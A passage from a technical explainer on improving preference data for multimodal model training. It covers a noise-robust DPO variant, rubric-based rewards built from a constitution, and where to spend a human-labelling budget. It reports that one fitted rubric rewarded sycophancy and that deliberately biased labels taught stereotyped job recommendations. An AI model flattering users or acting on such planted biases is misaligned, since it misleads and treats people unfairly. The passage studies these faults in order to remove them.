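$$m^*=\frac{1}{1-k}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The method sets $k$ from the average reward gap in each batch, starting at 0.5. At $k = 0.5$, the fitted gap is twice that of ordinary DPO. If only 40% of the labels are correct, the gap is −0.81 instead of −0.41, so the loss strengthens the wrong preference by treating the correct labels as noise.

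The method also needs a good estimate of which labels are doubtful. Zhang, Tang and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand to find an estimate that worked for each kind of rejected answer. In a test with only the answers written without the image, the wrong estimate lowered a score for resisting prior assumptions from 36.4 to 22.2, below ordinary DPO's 29.9. The researchers leave open whether the method can handle other kinds of noise in model-written data.

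### Rewards with visible parts

A rubric-based reward makes some unwanted preferences visible before training. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes how they should behave. They turned it into 329 separate criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum,

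$$r(x,y)=\sum_j w_j\,s_j(x,y).$$

The researchers fitted the weights to rankings by a language model guided by the constitution. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the weight on sycophancy was positive when the ranking model was Gemma 3 12B. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. With Gemma's weights, a more sycophantic answer would therefore earn a higher reward, all else being equal.

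In an ordinary reward model, such a preference is spread over millions of parameters, but here the curator can find its weight and change it. The researchers selected the answer to each prompt that scored highest under the changed reward and trained the models on these answers. A stronger penalty on sycophancy made all three models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user said they liked it, even for a kind of text left out of training. The curator can also fix the signs in advance, so that undesirable behaviours can't have positive weights and desirable ones can't have negative weights.

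A rubric can also block a bias if none of its criteria can express it. When preference labels were altered to favour job recommendations that match gender stereotypes, models trained with ordinary reward models learned much of this bias, but those trained with rubric-based rewards changed little, with or without fixed signs. The rubric penalizes treating people differently by gender, but no criterion records which gender benefits.

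The same property creates new blind spots, because the reward cannot directly detect behaviour that the rubric omits. The reward also depends on the model that grades each criterion. If the grader misread the photograph, a fixed positive weight on "describes relations correctly" would still reward the riding dog. Scoring five answers on 89 criteria takes 445 grades per prompt instead of five, and the sycophancy criterion also requires new answers to altered prompts. Gaebler and colleagues selected from fixed sets of answers, so their results don't show how well the reward holds up when a model is trained directly against it.

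### Where to spend human labels

Human labels help most on the types of pair that the scoring model usually gets wrong. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 5,000 differ in a relation. The scoring model is right on 40% of these, people would be right on 90%, and the budget covers 2,000 human labels.

| Use of the human labels | Relation pairs kept | Label accuracy on them | Correct minus wrong labels |
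|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0.40 | −1,000 |
| Spread at random over all pairs | 5,000 | 0.41 | −900 |
| Relation pairs only | 5,000 | 0.60 | +1,000 |
| Relation pairs only, and drop the other 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.90 | +1,600 |

If the labels are spread at random, only about 100 of them go to relation pairs, and the trained model still learns the wrong order. Concentrating the labels on relation pairs reverses the signal. Dropping the remaining machine-labelled relation pairs helps further, because they are wrong more often than right.

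The curator first has to find these pairs. A language model can compare two captions and flag a disagreement about a relation without seeing the photograph. If only half of the flagged pairs differ in a relation, the 2,000 labels correct only 1,000 such pairs. Keeping the other 4,000 would leave the accuracy at 0.50, so the trained model would get no useful signal about relations.

Labeling more pairs once is also better than labeling fewer pairs several times. With three people per pair, the budget covers 667 pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 97% of pairs, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about 630, compared with 1,600 when each pair is labeled once. Repeated labels are better for an audit, which needs a reliable answer for each pair.

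People answered 97% of SugarCrepe's replaced-relation items correctly, so 90% accuracy is plausible when the photograph is clear. On matters of taste, human labels can introduce the biases a curator wants to remove. Raters favoured images of men for some activities, and Gaebler and colleagues note that human judgments can favour sycophancy and harmful stereotypes. A factual question such as "Is the dog on the skateboard?" is less open to these biases than "Which caption is better?"
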